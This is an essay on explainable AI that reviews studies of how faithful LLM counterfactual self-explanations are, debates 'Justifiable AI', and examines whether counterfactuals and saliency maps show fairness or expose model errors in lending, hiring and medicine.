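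In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models that were current at the time for counterfactuals to their own predictions. In one task, the models predicted from age and education whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers collected each model's answer for every combination of age and education, so they knew the smallest change that would reverse each prediction. When they asked for a counterfactual without requiring the smallest change, the models' suggestions reversed the prediction 97% of the time on average, but the changes were usually much larger than necessary. In a similar task about house prices, OpenAI's o3 often responded to a request for a more expensive house by describing the largest house the data allowed. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the success rate on the income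 task fell to 36%. At that rate, an applicant who made the smallest change a model suggested would usually still be refused.

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, found the same kind of inconsistency, especially in mathematics. They asked one model to rewrite a word problem so that its answer would be 25. The correct answer to the rewritten problem was 22, and the model answered 26 when given that problem in a new conversation.

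Larger models may do better. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten models to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that the models' own classifications of them would change. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. When the models were first asked to identify their main reasons, their edits looked more sensible, because they more closely matched the passages that people had marked as important, but were less faithful, because they changed the model's answer less often.

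An explanation could still be useful without containing an exact counterfactual, if it helped people predict what the model would do in similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, most of them about patients, employees or household finances. A second model saw the first model's answer to one case and predicted its answer to the other, with and without the first model's explanation. The researchers measured the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

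(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if explanations raised accuracy from 80% to 86%, they would remove 6 of the 20 points of error, a gain of 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations contained some information about its behaviour.

Most of that information did not depend on the model having special access to its own workings. When the researchers substituted an explanation from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the gain was about nine-tenths as large. An explanation therefore helps mainly by setting out considerations that any capable model would probably use. It is least helpful when the model has done something odd, which is when an applicant most needs an explanation.

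Between 5% and 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. The gain was smallest on moral dilemmas, at 6%. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The model had stated the kind of normative premise that LIME can't supply, but its decisions did not consistently follow that premise.

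Hong and Roth (2026) found in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* that a model's own explanations helped both people and AI judges predict its answers to altered questions. For the AI judges, explanations written after the answer helped about as much as step-by-step reasoning.

Unusual behaviour is harder to predict. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) searched real conversations for surprising responses and edited the prompts to find out what had caused them. In one case, Google's Gemma model misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers changed two misleading parameter names to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30. Three tools that read a model's internal activity did not help another AI predict the results of such edits. Training models on the results improved their predictions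 of their own behaviour, but training them to write explanations had mixed effects.

### A second model that argues for the first

A written justification might not need to be faithful. *Three Observations about Justifying AI*, by Muralidharan, Schaefer and Savulescu, describes a medical system in which a black box makes a recommendation and a second algorithm writes a medical justification for it. Muralidharan and Savulescu developed this idea in 2026 under the name "Justifiable AI". In their version, the second model would learn from moral philosophy and other relevant subjects, and would argue that the recommendation is correct without trying to describe how the black box arrived at it.

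They illustrate the proposal with Dave, who has late-stage cancer and a few months to live. Chemotherapy and radiotherapy might give him a few more years, but would probably cause nausea, loss of appetite and mouth ulcers. Food is central to Dave's culture, and he sees little point in living if he can't enjoy eating with his community. Palliative care therefore suits his values better, although he doesn't see this clearly. His doctor, Susan, is inclined to recommend chemotherapy, but the system recommends palliative care, partly because of Dave's ethnic group.

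They would learn from a faithful explanation that ethnicity affected the recommendation. Dave might then reject it as discriminatory and choose a treatment that is worse for him. A justification would instead describe how much he would lose if he could no longer enjoy food. Susan already had his background in her notes but had overlooked it when weighing the side effects. Muralidharan and Savulescu conclude that a system that can justify its decisions in this way does not need to be transparent.

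The case does show that an unfaithful text can contain a good justification. Dave can judge how much food matters to him, so it doesn't matter who wrote the argument or what the black box calculated. The case also shows a risk in having the second model argue only for the black box's recommendation. If the black box had recommended chemotherapy, the second model could have written that the side effects were moderate and a few more years were worth them. That was Susan's mistaken reasoning, so she would probably have agreed. Asking the second model for the best argument for each treatment would have been safer, because the point about food would have come up whatever the black box recommended.

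Faithfulness matters more in another of their examples. The bank's system refuses Sam, who is Black and has a credit score of 680, and gives the reason that his score is below 720. It refuses similar White applicants only if they score below 660. Either limit would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, so nobody reading Sam's letter alone would notice a problem.

Muralidharan and Savulescu reply that an auditor could find the inconsistency by comparing the justifications for different applicants, without examining the black box. This works if the letters state the limits. But Claude's two loan decisions rested on a judgement about whether creditworthiness outweighed debt, and letters based on such judgements might never openly contradict each other. To discover that religion had made the difference, the auditor would have to change the religion and run the model again. That tests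 what the output depends on, so for this purpose the auditor can't ignore how the system reaches its decisions.

### How much should a persuasive text count?

One objection to Justifiable AI is that whether a decision is justified depends only on how reliable the system is. Suppose system A is right 99% of the time and gives no reasons, while system B is right 80% of the time and writes a justification for every answer. If they disagree, it seems sensible to trust A, whatever B has written.

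Muralidharan and Savulescu answer that B's text may identify a defeater, a fact that removes the usual grounds for trusting A in this case. For example, A might recommend a drug that, according to B's text, the patient is allergic to. If the doctor checks the patient's records and finds the allergy, A's 99% success rate is no longer strong evidence that the drug is right for this patient.

The reply is right about that case, but the doctor's confidence comes from checking the records. A text that only sounds convincing is much weaker evidence. Suppose B makes 1,000 decisions, 800 of them correct, and writes a persuasive text for 95% of the correct decisions and 90% of the wrong ones.

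| | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Decisions with a persuasive text | 760 | 180 | 81% |
| Decisions whose text still persuades after readers see through half of those for wrong decisions | 760 | 90 | 89% |

A persuasive text should raise a reader's confidence in B's decision only from 80% to about 81%, because B writes nearly as persuasively when it is wrong. If readers can recognize and reject half of the persuasive texts for wrong decisions, without rejecting any for right ones, their confidence in the rest should rise to about 89%. If they instead rejected half of all persuasive texts, regardless of whether the decision was right, their confidence in the rest would stay at about 81%.

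In general, the text multiplies the odds that the decision is correct by a ratio:

P(persuasive text | correct) / P(persuasive text | wrong)

The ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, before readers look for mistakes, and 0.95 / 0.45, or about 2.1, afterwards.

Even the higher ratio would rarely justify preferring B to A. Suppose both systems answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions and make their mistakes independently. They will disagree on about 206 questions, and A will be right on 198 of them. If B's texts persuade at the same rates as before, readers would have to catch about 96% of B's persuasive mistakes for the texts they still accept to make B as likely to be right as A. A text can meet that standard by pointing to an allergy in the patient's records, but not just by being well written.

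Muralidharan and Savulescu accept that people may fall for bad arguments, but say a sound argument can still justify a decision. They add that a more reliable system would produce fewer bad arguments. That is true, but if B were right 95% of the time, the reader's confidence would come from that track record, and a persuasive text would add almost nothing to the 95%.

They also expect readers to catch many mistakes, because an argument for a wrong decision must contain a false claim or a faulty step, and people are better at finding errors in other people's arguments than at constructing sound arguments of their own. But to catch an omission, readers have to notice something that isn't in the text. A letter that justifies refusing a loan by citing two recent defaults may be accurate in every detail and still leave out the illness that caused them. The borrower would notice, but a manager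 who reviewed the letter might not.

Written justifications can make AI judges more willing to accept answers in general without clearly helping them tell right from wrong. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 AI models images, questions about the images, and answers to judge. Without an explanation, the models rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average. When a short, plausible justification accompanied the same answers, they rejected only 29.7%. The share of correct answers they rejected also fell, from 23.3% to 12.6%.

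If judges with those average rates reviewed B's 1,000 decisions, 84% of the decisions they accepted without reading a justification would be correct, compared with 83% of those they accepted after reading one. Two of the judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, however, rejected more wrong answers after reading the justifications. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that models accepted objections more often when the objections contained more reasoning, whether or not that reasoning was correct, and less often when the model's original answer was right. Only trials with people can show whether human readers would do better or worse than these models.

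The value of a written justification therefore depends on how well its reader can tell good arguments from bad ones, which depends largely on what the reader can check. Dave knows whether he could bear to stop enjoying food, and a doctor can look up an allergy. A loan applicant who reads that people in her position often default cannot check this claim, because the bank holds the repayment records that distinguish the mill town from the port.

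## Can a counterfactual show that a decision was fair or unfair?

The applicant can't check the bank's claims about repayment, but she may be able to find out whether it treated her like other applicants. To do that, she needs to know what the bank would have decided if she had been a man, or white, or ten years younger. Anyone who can run the model on an altered application can try to answer that without seeing repayment records.

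Leben (2023) argues in *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* that explanations matter to the people subject to a decision as evidence that it was fair, and that counterfactuals provide this evidence best. Leben begins with Joseph, a Californian with an excellent credit score of 820. Bank of America refused him a credit card, partly because of a second score from another company. When Joseph asked that company how it had calculated the score, he got no satisfactory answer. Leben thinks Joseph was owed evidence that the refusal was fair, which is different from an account of how the scoring model works.

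### Leben's two kinds of evidence

A counterfactual is positive evidence of fairness when it shows that the decision depended on something the person could have controlled, as in "If you had paid off $2,000 of debt, we would have approved you." It is negative evidence of fairness when it shows that the decision did not depend on something that should be irrelevant, as in "If you had been a man, we would still have refused you."

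Both rest on a theory of fairness called liberal egalitarianism. In the version Leben uses, everyone should have certain basic goods, such as emergency medical care, whatever they have done. Beyond those, institutions may treat people differently only because of things those people could plausibly control. A lender may count late payments against an applicant, but not her parents' education, even if it predicts default.

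Control comes in degrees. Leben ranks "if you had paid off $2,000" as better evidence than "if you had paid off $5,000", and puts "if you had paid off $5,000 and changed careers" last, because it requires the greatest sacrifice of the person's other goals. The change doesn't have to be possible now. If an applicant would have got the loan by making last year's payments on time, that still supports the refusal, even though she can't undo the missed payments. Leben therefore thinks a lender who has refused someone fairly doesn't owe them recourse. Feature attributions are not essential either, since a SHAP value for debt doesn't show how much less debt would have been enough.

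Leben offers this both as an ethical claim and as an account of what people want from explanations. Leben admits that the second part is speculative, and the evidence for it comes from other people's studies. In one, participants read about Anna, who could win chocolates by solving a multiplication problem in her head. She picked one of two sealed envelopes, got the harder problem and failed. Most participants said things would have been better if she had picked the other envelope. Few thought of her being better at arithmetic or having a calculator. This suggests that people think first of alternatives within someone's control, but it doesn't show that they think an outcome is fairer when such an alternative existed. Studies of automated decisions come closer to showing this. In those studies, people's fairness judgements depended on whether a feature was voluntary and whether it was relevant,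 though participants varied widely.

The ethical claim also has a problem. Suppose an employer tells a rejected applicant, "If you had installed a different web browser, we would have interviewed you." Installing a browser takes a few minutes, so this should be excellent evidence of fairness if control is what matters, but most applicants would take it as evidence of unfairness. Leben mentions an alternative account on which a feature must be relevant to the decision's purpose, and the browser might fail that test. But the employer could cite the study mentioned earlier, in which workers who had installed such a browser stayed longer in their jobs, and the counterfactual can't settle whether that makes the browser relevant.

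### Defeating a justification and establishing one

Suppose an employer says it rejected an applicant, Kenji, purely because of his qualifications. This implies that his race, sex and religion made no difference. If he would have been hired had he been white, that alone makes the employer's claim false. If he would still have been rejected, the claim has passed one test, but his sex or religion might have made a difference. The test also doesn't show whether the employer asked for the right qualifications.

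The Kenji example comes from Huang and Grote's *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026). In their version, he would have been hired if he had one more year of experience, and also if he were white. Software that reports only the nearest counterfactual might tell him only about the experience, which is true and sounds harmless. Huang and Grote argue that he may still rely on the counterfactual about race, because there may be no sensible way to measure which change is smaller. They also think it isn't enough to tell him the main factor in the decision, because race can be a minor factor and still be an unacceptable one.

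A counterfactual can undermine the justification for a decision without showing what the right decision would have been. In the earlier example, Sam's bank required a higher credit score from Black applicants. "If you had been white, we would have approved you" refutes the bank's claim that his score was simply too low. But the bank could treat people equally either by approving Sam or by refusing white applicants with the same score.

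The counterfactual also defeats the claim only if race shouldn't count in the decision. For example, "If you had been a woman, we would not have invited you for prostate screening" reveals nothing unfair, because sex is relevant to that screening. In lending and hiring, most people already accept that race shouldn't count, and the law often enforces this norm, so applicants rarely have to argue for it.

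Kenji's counterfactual supports a conclusion only about him. As Huang and Grote point out, it doesn't show that the model disadvantages people of his race as a group. Even a model that performs similarly for every group may have discriminated against him.

### Kyle Behm's personality tests

In 2012 a student called Kyle Behm applied online for hourly jobs at seven American companies, including the supermarket chain Kroger. He had done similar work before, but all seven turned him down. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Are workplace personality tests fair?*, a Kroger employee told him he had scored "red" on a personality test, which indicated he might ignore customers if he felt upset or angry. The test asked applicants whether they agreed with statements such as "You are always cheerful." Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about 18 months earlier. His father, a retired lawyer,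 filed discrimination charges with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission.

Huang and Grote think a particularly relevant counterfactual is that Behm would have got an interview if he had not scored badly on the tests. If this is false, it is hard to see how he has a case, because he can't say that the companies rejected him over the tests. If it is true, his case also requires that his disorder caused the low score and that it was irrelevant, or not relevant enough, to how well he would do the job.

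The U.S. Code's *§ 12112. Discrimination* prohibits employment tests that "screen out or tend to screen out" people with disabilities, unless the tests are shown to be job-related and consistent with business necessity. So Behm has to link the test to his disability, and the employer then has to justify using it.

Querying the scoring software would not establish either fact. If the software takes only Behm's answers as input, it has no entry for bipolar disorder that anyone could change. "If you did not have bipolar disorder, you would have scored higher" is then a claim about how Behm would have answered. Testing that claim requires comparing people who have the disorder with people who don't.

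*Screening Out Neurodiversity* (Wiggleton-Little and Callender, 2023) reports that Behm noticed an overlap between the test's questions and those used to diagnose his bipolar disorder. This is suggestive, but the paper gives stronger evidence for autism, citing a review of studies with almost 4,000 participants which found that autistic people scored lower on all five of the traits that many of these tests measure. Behm would have needed similar evidence about bipolar disorder.

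On the second fact, Behm said that his disorder had never been an issue in his previous jobs and that his references would have confirmed this. Wiggleton-Little and Callender report that the five traits the tests measure account for only about 5–7% of the variation in measures of job performance, although some individual traits do better on particular measures. A weak predictor can still help a company sort thousands of applicants, but it will often be wrong about individual applicants. Huang and Grote add that another applicant might have the same score and the same counterfactual but a work record that the disorder had affected. The same explanation would then help Behm but not the other applicant.

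An applicant also has to recognise that a feature is suspect. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, doubts that most people in Behm's position would have complained if their fathers had not been lawyers. Some employers use credit scores to judge trustworthiness. An applicant who learns that she was rejected because of her credit score probably won't know that the employer used it this way, or that it may be a poor guide to trustworthiness.

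### Ruling discrimination out

Testing one protected feature at a time can miss discrimination. To extend an example from Huang and Grote, suppose a company's model selects only white men for interview, and a Black woman asks whether her race or her sex made the difference. The model would still reject her if only her race or only her sex were changed.

| Change to the application | Result |
|---|---|
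| None (Black woman) | Rejected |
| Race only (white woman) | Rejected |
| Sex only (Black man) | Rejected |
| Race and sex (white man) | Interviewed |

The problem appears only in the last row. The company could truthfully tell her that she would still have been rejected if she had been white, and that she would still have been rejected if she had been a man.

If each of *k* protected features can be changed or left alone, there are 2ᵏ − 1 combinations to test, excluding the one that changes nothing. That is 3 for two features, 7 for three, 31 for five and 1,023 for ten. The formula assumes that each feature has only two values. Five racial categories and two sexes give 5 × 2 − 1 = 9 alternatives instead of 3.

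Huang and Grote see this growth as a problem because of the resources it requires. But a bank could run 31 altered applications through a simple credit model almost instantly. Deciding which features belong on the list is harder, and few applicants would read 31 counterfactuals even if the bank supplied them.

Passing all 31 tests would clear only one decision, and the model might still be biased. Suppose a bank uses the loan formula from earlier sections but deducts 5 points from women. A woman whose finances are worth 47 points scores 42, so the bank refuses her. It would also refuse a man with the same finances, because his score of 47 is below the pass mark of 50. Her sex didn't change the decision, even though the model penalises every woman.

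The penalty does appear in the explanations. The bank would tell her she needed $8,000 more income and tell the man he needed $3,000 more. An auditor should therefore compare scores or explanations as well as decisions. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) matches similar applicants from different demographic groups and checks whether their explanations are consistent.

A model that treats every group identically can still make unjustified decisions. The original loan formula would pass all these tests in the port because it used neither race nor sex, but the bank's policy didn't support the formula's refusals there.

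### A model that never sees race

If a model doesn't take race as an input, changing only an applicant's race can't change its output, so the model will always pass a counterfactual test for race. It may still use postcode, which is a good indicator of race in a segregated city. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) describes a lender that ignores race but refuses people who attended a particular high school. Fagan finds no clear legal test in the United States for when such proxies are allowed.

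Banning every input that correlates with race wouldn't work. The law professor Yang and a co-author show that nearly all the inputs such algorithms use correlate with it. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) takes a narrower definition of a proxy from the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz, under which a feature is a proxy if it predicts the outcome because of its association with a protected characteristic.

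The difference matters in a case like this one. An employer wants people who will stay for at least a year, and its model favours applicants from Southside over applicants from Northside. The two districts supply equal numbers of employees. In Northside 80% of them are Black and 20% are white, and in Southside the proportions are reversed. Here are two possible reasons why the postcode predicts who stays:

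| Share who stay a year | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| **If long commutes make people leave** | | |
| Black employees | 64% | 76% |
| White employees | 64% | 76% |
| All employees | 64% | 76% |
| **If managers treat Black employees badly** | | |
| Black employees | 60% | 60% |
| White employees | 80% | 80% |
| All employees | 64% | 76% |

A model trained on postcodes alone learns only from the "all employees" rows, which are the same in both cases. A rejected Northside applicant would therefore get the same true counterfactual: "If you had lived in Southside, we would have interviewed you." Postcode is a proxy on the narrower definition only in the second case, where it predicts nothing once we compare people of the same race. To tell the cases apart, the employer has to break down its staff records by race.

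The first case may still be objectionable. According to The Wall Street Journal, Xerox found that customer-service employees who got to work faster tended to stay longer. Its managers stopped using commuting time because they decided it could disadvantage applicants from minority neighbourhoods. They accepted a less accurate prediction for the sake of fairness, and no counterfactual could have shown that they should.

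Some computer scientists have tried to build proxies into the test itself. In 2017 Kusner and colleagues proposed a definition called counterfactual fairness, which changes a person's race in a causal model and lets the effects of race change with it. For someone with race *a* and other data *x*, the prediction must satisfy

P(prediction if race were *a* | *x*, *a*) = P(prediction if race were *b* | *x*, *a*)

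for every other race *b* and every possible prediction. Only things that race does not influence stay fixed. If race influences where people live, a Black applicant from Northside might have lived in Southside had he been white, so the employer's model fails.

This test flags postcode in both halves of the table, because it checks what race influences, not why postcode predicts who stays. Most lending models could also fail it. Leben cites 2019 median wealth of about $24,000 for Black families in the United States, against $188,000 for white families. If race influences income and debt through past and present discrimination, a model that uses either is likely to fail. Later versions of the definition allow some causal routes and forbid others, so someone has to decide whether income is an acceptable route. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* adds that accurate causal models are difficult to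 build in practice.

### Can anyone change only a person's race?

The simpler test also faces the more basic objection that its question may not make sense. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) notes that American law and audit studies both rely on the question of how someone would have been treated "had their race and only their race been different". Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) object to this question in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, with the example of Nora, who is refused a loan. To assess the claim "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied the loan", we have to imagine someone who differs from Nora only in race.

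Whether we can do this depends on what race is. Kasirzadeh and Smart describe three views:

- Biological essentialists think that races are groups with distinctive inherited traits. On this view we can imagine changing Nora's traits and leaving the rest of her life alone, but the view is scientifically discredited.
- Racial sceptics think that races don't exist, so there is nothing to change.
- Social constructivists think that history, power and the way people treat one another created racial categories. On some versions, belonging to a race partly consists in occupying a certain place in a social hierarchy.

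The third view is the biggest problem for the race test, because many scholars hold it and it doesn't deny that racism is real. If being Latina partly consists in how society has treated Nora, we can't remove it while keeping her social position the same. An extreme comparison is asking how a bank would have treated a mother if she weren't a parent but still had her children. Kasirzadeh and Smart conclude that the race test needs something like the first view, which almost nobody who uses the test would want to defend.

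A second problem is which imaginary Nora to compare with the real one. She might keep her surname, school and neighbourhood, or some of these might change along with her race. The counterfactual could be true of one version and false of another, and nothing in the model determines which version is the right comparison.

Defenders of the test can reply that it concerns how the model treats an input. If an application form has a box for race, an auditor can change the entry from "Latina" to "white" and run the model again without settling what race is. Wiggleton-Little and Callender describe a reporter who took a personality test twice with identical answers, once as a woman and once as a man, and got two different results. We can see that the scoring depended on which box the reporter ticked without having a theory of gender. The sentence about religion that changed Claude's loan decision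 is a similar case.

On this reply, counterfactuals can still defeat a justification. If a bank says it ignores race, but changing the race entry on the form changes the decision, the bank's claim is false. But the accurate counterfactual is now "If your form had said 'white', we would have approved you", which is about the form rather than Nora. Finding that the entry makes no difference is therefore much weaker evidence of fairness. On a constructivist view, Nora's neighbourhood and school may be part of what being Latina involves in her city, so a model that penalises them might be responding to her race even if changing the entry has no effect. Hu (2024), in *What is "Race" in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?*, argues that we need a constructivist theory of race to decide when a decision based on a correlate of race is based on race.

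Kusner and colleagues suggested changing how people perceive someone's race instead of race itself. Kasirzadeh and Smart object that people don't agree on what they are perceiving, so the researcher still has to choose a theory of race first. Leben answers that the test changes the features that most closely predict race, and that an unchanged decision is evidence that these features probably played no significant part. This goes further than changing one box, but someone has to choose which features to change. If the auditor changes income too, Nora is being compared with someone richer, whom a bank might have good reason to treat differently, but if income is left out, the test will miss any discrimination that works through it.

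## Do explanations help developers and users find errors?

The tests for discrimination need an auditor who already suspects that race, sex or religion might change the result. But a model can also rely on something nobody suspected. The second thesis, that post-hoc explanations are worth having because they expose errors, would be far more valuable if it covered such cases too. The evidence differs for developers and users. Developers examine a whole model, can run it as often as they like and want to repair it. Users, such as doctors and loan officers, must decide whether to follow the model's advice in a single case.

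### Faults that developers have found

The best-known success involves a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the photographs. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately created this fault by training the model on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, but the model had misclassified a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the model and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations of the same predictions.

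| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as something the model might use | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations seem to have helped, although 12 students had thought of snow without them. The study had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the change may have come from thinking about the question again.

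A less famous experiment in the same paper is better evidence, because its fault came from a dataset that researchers actually used. Two classifiers sorted online newsgroup posts by whether they were about atheism or Christianity. One had learned from the raw posts, including their headers and authors' names, and the other from posts in which the researchers had removed many of these clues by hand.

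| Accuracy on | Trained on raw posts | Trained on cleaned posts |
|---|---|---|
| Other posts from the same newsgroups | 94.0% | 88.6% |
| Web pages about the same subjects | 57.3% | 69.0% |

A developer who checked accuracy in the usual way, on posts held back from training, would have picked the worse classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues recruited online workers who knew a little about religion but were not experts in machine learning. After reading explanations of a few posts, these workers usually picked the better one. Other workers improved the worse classifier by deleting words from the explanations that had nothing to do with religion. Each round took a worker just under four minutes, and after three rounds the classifier did much better on the web pages, which the workers didn't know existed.

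In 2020 several teams reported neural networks that could detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way. Their 408 X-rays of infected patients came mostly from figures in scientific publications and other online sources, while the 112,120 X-rays of uninfected patients came from one American hospital. The networks did well on other images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from a region of Spain.

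This drop showed that something was wrong before anyone had looked at an explanation. Saliency maps then suggested the cause. They often highlighted the lungs, as they should, but also the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, which looked different in the two sources. Other maps highlighted arrows drawn on the published figures, and the edges of the image, where differences in how patients were positioned would show up.

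DeGrave and colleagues tested the maps by swapping the left and right markers between an infected patient's X-ray and an uninfected patient's. The predicted odds of COVID-19 moved in the expected direction, while swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. They also trained a second kind of network to redraw an uninfected patient's X-ray to resemble an infected patient's, which amounts to a visual counterfactual explanation. It altered the lungs, but it often added or removed markers too.

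### Faults that nobody suspects

In these cases, people could see what was wrong as soon as the explanation drew attention to it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when the tester doesn't know what to look for. In its hypothetical example, an engineer receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a tag one hospital prints on its images.

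To study this, the researchers deliberately trained faulty models. For example, they pasted a hospital tag onto every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty, so the model learned to associate the tag with that age group. They counted a model as faulty if adding the tag to other X-rays changed its answer to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it did so less than 10% of the time. They made similar models that relied on a striped pattern or a blurred background.

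They then ran both kinds of model on images with the tag, and measured how closely each saliency map resembled an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. A score of 1 means two maps are identical, and unrelated images score close to 0. The ranges cover four ways of making the maps.

| Resemblance to a map of the tag alone | Hand X-rays | Dog photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty models, which relied on the tag | 0.65–0.81 | 0.71–0.88 |
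| Sound models, which ignored the tag | 0.46–0.61 | 0.73–0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag whether or not the model relied on it. For the dog photographs, the ranges for the two cases overlap almost entirely. A highlighted tag therefore gives an engineer little reason to conclude that the model used it, and an engineer who drew that conclusion anyway might discard a good model.

The engineer is worse off if she happens to look only at images without the tag, because they contain nothing suspicious to highlight. The maps from faulty and sound models did differ somewhat on such images, but an engineer with only one model can't make that comparison. The methods did poorly on the blurred background even when the tester knew about it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds that some explanation methods may be able to detect unsuspected faults, and proposes a way to score all methods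 on a common scale. But it also addresses whether explanations of faulty and sound models differ, which is easier than noticing a fault in a single model.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a trial with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). People who saw a faulty model's predictions without explanations gave it a median rating of 4. With explanations the median fell to 3, so the explanations raised some doubt without leading people to reject the model. Among people warned about possible faults, the median fell to 2, but only with a method called TCAV. TCAV measures how much the output depends on a concept the tester names, such as stripes, so the tester can use it only to confirm a fault they already suspect.

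An explanation exposes an error when it conflicts with something the reader knows independently. The students knew without LIME that snow is not part of a wolf, and the online workers knew without it that an author's name is irrelevant to atheism. The conflict also has to be visible in the explanation, which is true of a tag but not of a slight blur. Developers often know enough to check explanations of how a model classifies photographs, since almost anyone can tell an animal from its background. The knowledge needed to check explanations of loan decisions is much harder to get. If SHAP gives an applicant's debt a contribution of −10, the number looks wrong only to someone who already knows how much debt matters in her town.

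### Doctors with a biased assistant

Doctors know a lot about what should matter in an X-ray, so they should be good at spotting a bad explanation. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a randomised study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. For some patients they also saw a prediction from a reasonably accurate model, and for others one from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians also saw saliency maps, shown as heatmaps over the X-rays.

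Without any AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from this baseline in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Clinicians did about 11 points worse with the biased model than without AI. Adding heatmaps recovered about 2 of those points, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a worthwhile benefit remains possible. But even a gain of 7.2 would have left the clinicians about 4 points worse off than without AI.

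One of the biased models gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the model's heatmaps highlighted bones, because low bone density is a sign of age. Every clinician in the study presumably knew that pneumonia affects the lungs, so they had an independent standard that the explanation failed to meet, yet many still followed the advice. Jabbour told the university that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating. The independent standard is therefore necessary but not enough, because a bright patch over the collarbone doesn't show that the model is using age. The doctor has to work out what the patch means and then decide whether it discredits the prediction.

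This study looked at wrong advice separately, which matters because overall accuracy can rise in two ways, only one of which involves spotting errors (*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 2026). Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree about 40 patients, and the AI is right about 30 of them.

| | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Net gain in correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 15 of 30 | 5 of 10 | 10 |
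| Explanations make the doctor more trusting | 24 of 30 | 8 of 10 | 16 |
| Explanations make the doctor more discerning | 18 of 30 | 2 of 10 | 16 |

Both kinds of explanation would look equally successful in a study that reported only the last column. But the more trusting doctor accepts more of the AI's mistakes than before, and would do badly if the AI got worse.

### What newer studies found

Research since then has not found a consistent benefit. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*. Explanations improved performance in five of the 13 studies that measured their effect on it, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. In three studies, explanations made wrong advice more harmful because they persuaded clinicians to accept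 it. In two others, clinicians trusted the AI less when they saw it explain incorrect advice, as defenders of explanations hope. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinics.

Some apparent benefits of explanations actually come from the AI's prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, another review from 2026, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map. The improvement from adding the saliency map was not statistically significant.

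Studies outside medicine show the same pattern. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance, but adding explanations to the AI's predictions did not improve it further. In the visual reasoning task of *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), most of the gain again came from the prediction, and no extra form of support was significantly better than another. People were most accurate when they saw the probabilities the AI assigned to its answers, though this difference could have been due to chance.

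Fluent explanations from language models have not made users reliably better at finding an AI's errors. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only the AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. About the same share of people outperformed the AI when they also read a neutral explanation, and a smaller share did when the explanation was designed to have low or extreme persuasiveness.

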